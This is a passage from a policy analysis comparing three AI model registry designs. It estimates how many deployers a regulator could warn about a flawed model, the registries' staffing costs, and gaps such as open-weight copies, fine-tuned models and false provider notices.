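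Under design C, she can search for high-risk uses of calder-4 and warn the listed deployers immediately. If deployers register at the same rate as small trial sponsors, about 86 per cent, the registry would list 258 of the 300. If the quarterly reconciliation then finds half of the missing 42, the total would rise to 279. To find the last 21, she would have to make 65 inquiries: one to Calder, 20 to the software firms and 44 to the direct customers that have no entry.

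| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time the version is wrong | 75% | 7% if notices take a week; 1% if they take a day | Same as B |
| High-risk deployers she can warn immediately | None | None | 279 of 300 |
| Inquiries needed to find the rest | 121 | 121 | 65 |

The figure of 279 may be optimistic. The 86 per cent is the share of registered trials that sponsors registered on time, but only 53 per cent of published trials were registered at all. At that rate, and with the same success in reconciliation, the official could immediately warn roughly 230 deployers. If dead entries were as common as in the Drug Code Directory, where they make up 28 per cent, she would also send about 110 warnings to organisations that had stopped using the model.

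### Cases that break the designs

Open-weight models cause the most trouble, because nobody notifies the registry when a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. To measure how far such copies spread, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the exact names of 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them (22 per cent) in use or at least mentioned in more than 5,000 repositories. Over 1,200 apps on Hugging Face also referred to the flagged models. One text classifier appeared in 449 repositories, and developers had made 24 other models from it.

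A regulator could run the same search for a flawed open-weight model and write to whoever maintains the code. The search would miss renamed copies of the model and private software, which probably includes most hospital systems. Nguyen and colleagues also found no sign in the code they analysed that developers checked where a model came from. An official list of hashes would therefore do little until the software that loads models automatically checks them against it.

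Fine-tuned copies are even harder to follow. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of people who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face, found that most of them want to trace a model's ancestry but don't yet do so, because many developers don't document which model they started from. California already requires some disclosure about training data, but *Model Maps* (2026) points out that a developer can report using synthetic data without identifying its source. It argues that regulators should require documentation of the models and data that a new model depends on. Under design C, high-risk deployers would have to name the parent model wherever they run their copy, but no bill or hosting record would reveal which deployers hadn't filed.

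A rule based on public release would also miss models used only inside the developer's company. McKernon and colleagues accept this gap for now, although they think governments should eventually see models during development. Design B could require an entry once a version has been in regular internal use for 30 days, or as soon as it can change code or start training runs without a person's approval. This would leave out most short-lived experiments. Checking such an entry would require inspecting the company's servers.

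Small firms would have the most trouble with design C. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, even though they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. If each of the 300 high-risk deployers spent 3.3 hours reading the rules, they would spend 990 hours on Calder 4 alone. If the eight software firms filed for their 240 clients, only 68 organisations would have to read the rules, and the total would fall to 224 hours. A small provider without release software could file its notices through a web form, but someone would have to remember to do it.

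Foreign providers can ignore a fine. Company registries deal with a similar problem by requiring each company to name an agent who can accept legal papers, and an AI registry could require foreign providers to name one in the country. The regulator can also forbid domestic hosting companies and public buyers to host or buy unregistered models. This ban works much less well for models with published weights, because hospitals can download them from anywhere.

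Some providers will file false notices. *AgentProv* cites an earlier audit of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, in which 11 appeared to be serving something different from the published version. Some of those 11 may have been honest. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that such tests usually compare a service with one reference setup, so an honest provider that changes its setup can look like one that has swapped the model. A failed test should therefore lead to an inspection rather than a fine.

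Under design B, an inspector would visit 48 of the 90 lines each year, so a provider with a false entry would have a 53 per cent chance of a visit within one year and a 78 per cent chance within two. The signed notice would then prove what the provider had told the regulator. An audit of 320 out of 27,000 deployments is enough to measure the registry's accuracy, but it gives a deployer with a false entry only about a 1 per cent chance of inspection each year.

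### How many entries and how many staff

The three designs differ most in how many deployers the regulator has to deal with. These estimates assume the same 90 lines and 27,000 deployments, and 1,600 working hours per person per year.

| | Filings a year | Staff hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 90 returns | 1,080 | Under 1 |
| Design B | 360 notices and 1,080 confirmations | About 4,200 | About 3 |
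| Design C | B's filings and 108,000 deployer confirmations | About 13,700 | About 9 |

Design A's hours allow half a day to review each return and a full day to check it. Design B needs two engineers to run the system, and their work makes up three-quarters of its hours. The 48 audits would take two days each. If every service allowed outside monitoring, monitoring the 90 lines would also produce about 77 alarms a year, each taking about three hours.

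Design C adds about 9,500 hours. Officials would spend a day on each audited deployment, for a total of 2,560 hours. Reconciliation would take another 2,700 hours if 5 per cent of deployments failed to match the hosting companies' lists each quarter and each mismatch took half an hour to resolve. Helping about 6,100 filers would take roughly 3,100 hours, and phoning late filers would take 1,200. These hours are guesses, and the first reconciliation would surely take longer than later ones because the lists would be least accurate then.

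The burden on filers would be larger. In the first year, organisations would spend about 20,000 hours just reading the rules if suppliers filed for their clients, and about 89,000 hours if they did not. A regulator who wants to reduce the burden of design C should therefore simplify the rules before cutting staff.

One way to pay for the regulator's work is to charge large developers a share of the cost of the office that oversees them, as New York's law does. If 30 providers split the cost of nine staff equally, each would pay less than a third of one salary.

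### Asking only when something goes wrong

A government could give officials the power to demand information when they need it instead of keeping a standing registry. Nobody would have to maintain entries that might never be needed, attackers would have no central list of hospitals to steal, and the information would be current when it arrived. The Dutch Court of Audit's survey is good evidence for this approach, since government organisations named hundreds of AI systems that were missing from the public register.

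In the Calder case, an official would need to make 121 inquiries with no registry or with designs A or B, which don't list deployers. Design C would save her 56 inquiries, or 28 hours per incident at half an hour each. The regulator would have to trace about 490 incidents a year to save the 13,700 hours of work that design C requires, so saving officials' time is a poor argument for it.

Speed is a better argument for design C. If every company takes two working days to answer, the official waits two days for Calder's customer list and two more for the software firms' client lists. Under design C, she could warn 279 deployers within the first hour. A four-day delay could mean many more wrong records if the model summarises medicine doses, but it would hardly matter if the model drafts adverts.

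Officials can't get information on demand unless somebody has kept it. In GAO's facial recognition study, 13 of the 14 federal agencies that used outside systems in criminal investigations did not track which ones their staff used, and LetterBrief's maker may have kept no record of its versions either. Officials also need to know which companies make the models and which hospitals use them. Otherwise they can't send demands, choose which hospitals to inspect first, or count the models in use.

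American banks combine the two approaches by keeping their own inventories, which examiners can ask to see. A law could require every AI provider and deployer to keep a dated log of the versions it runs and hand it over within 24 hours of a request. Low-risk deployers then wouldn't have to register at all. The regulator would still need design B's notices to know which providers and versions exist, and it would need returns from deployers where a four-day delay could lead to injury.
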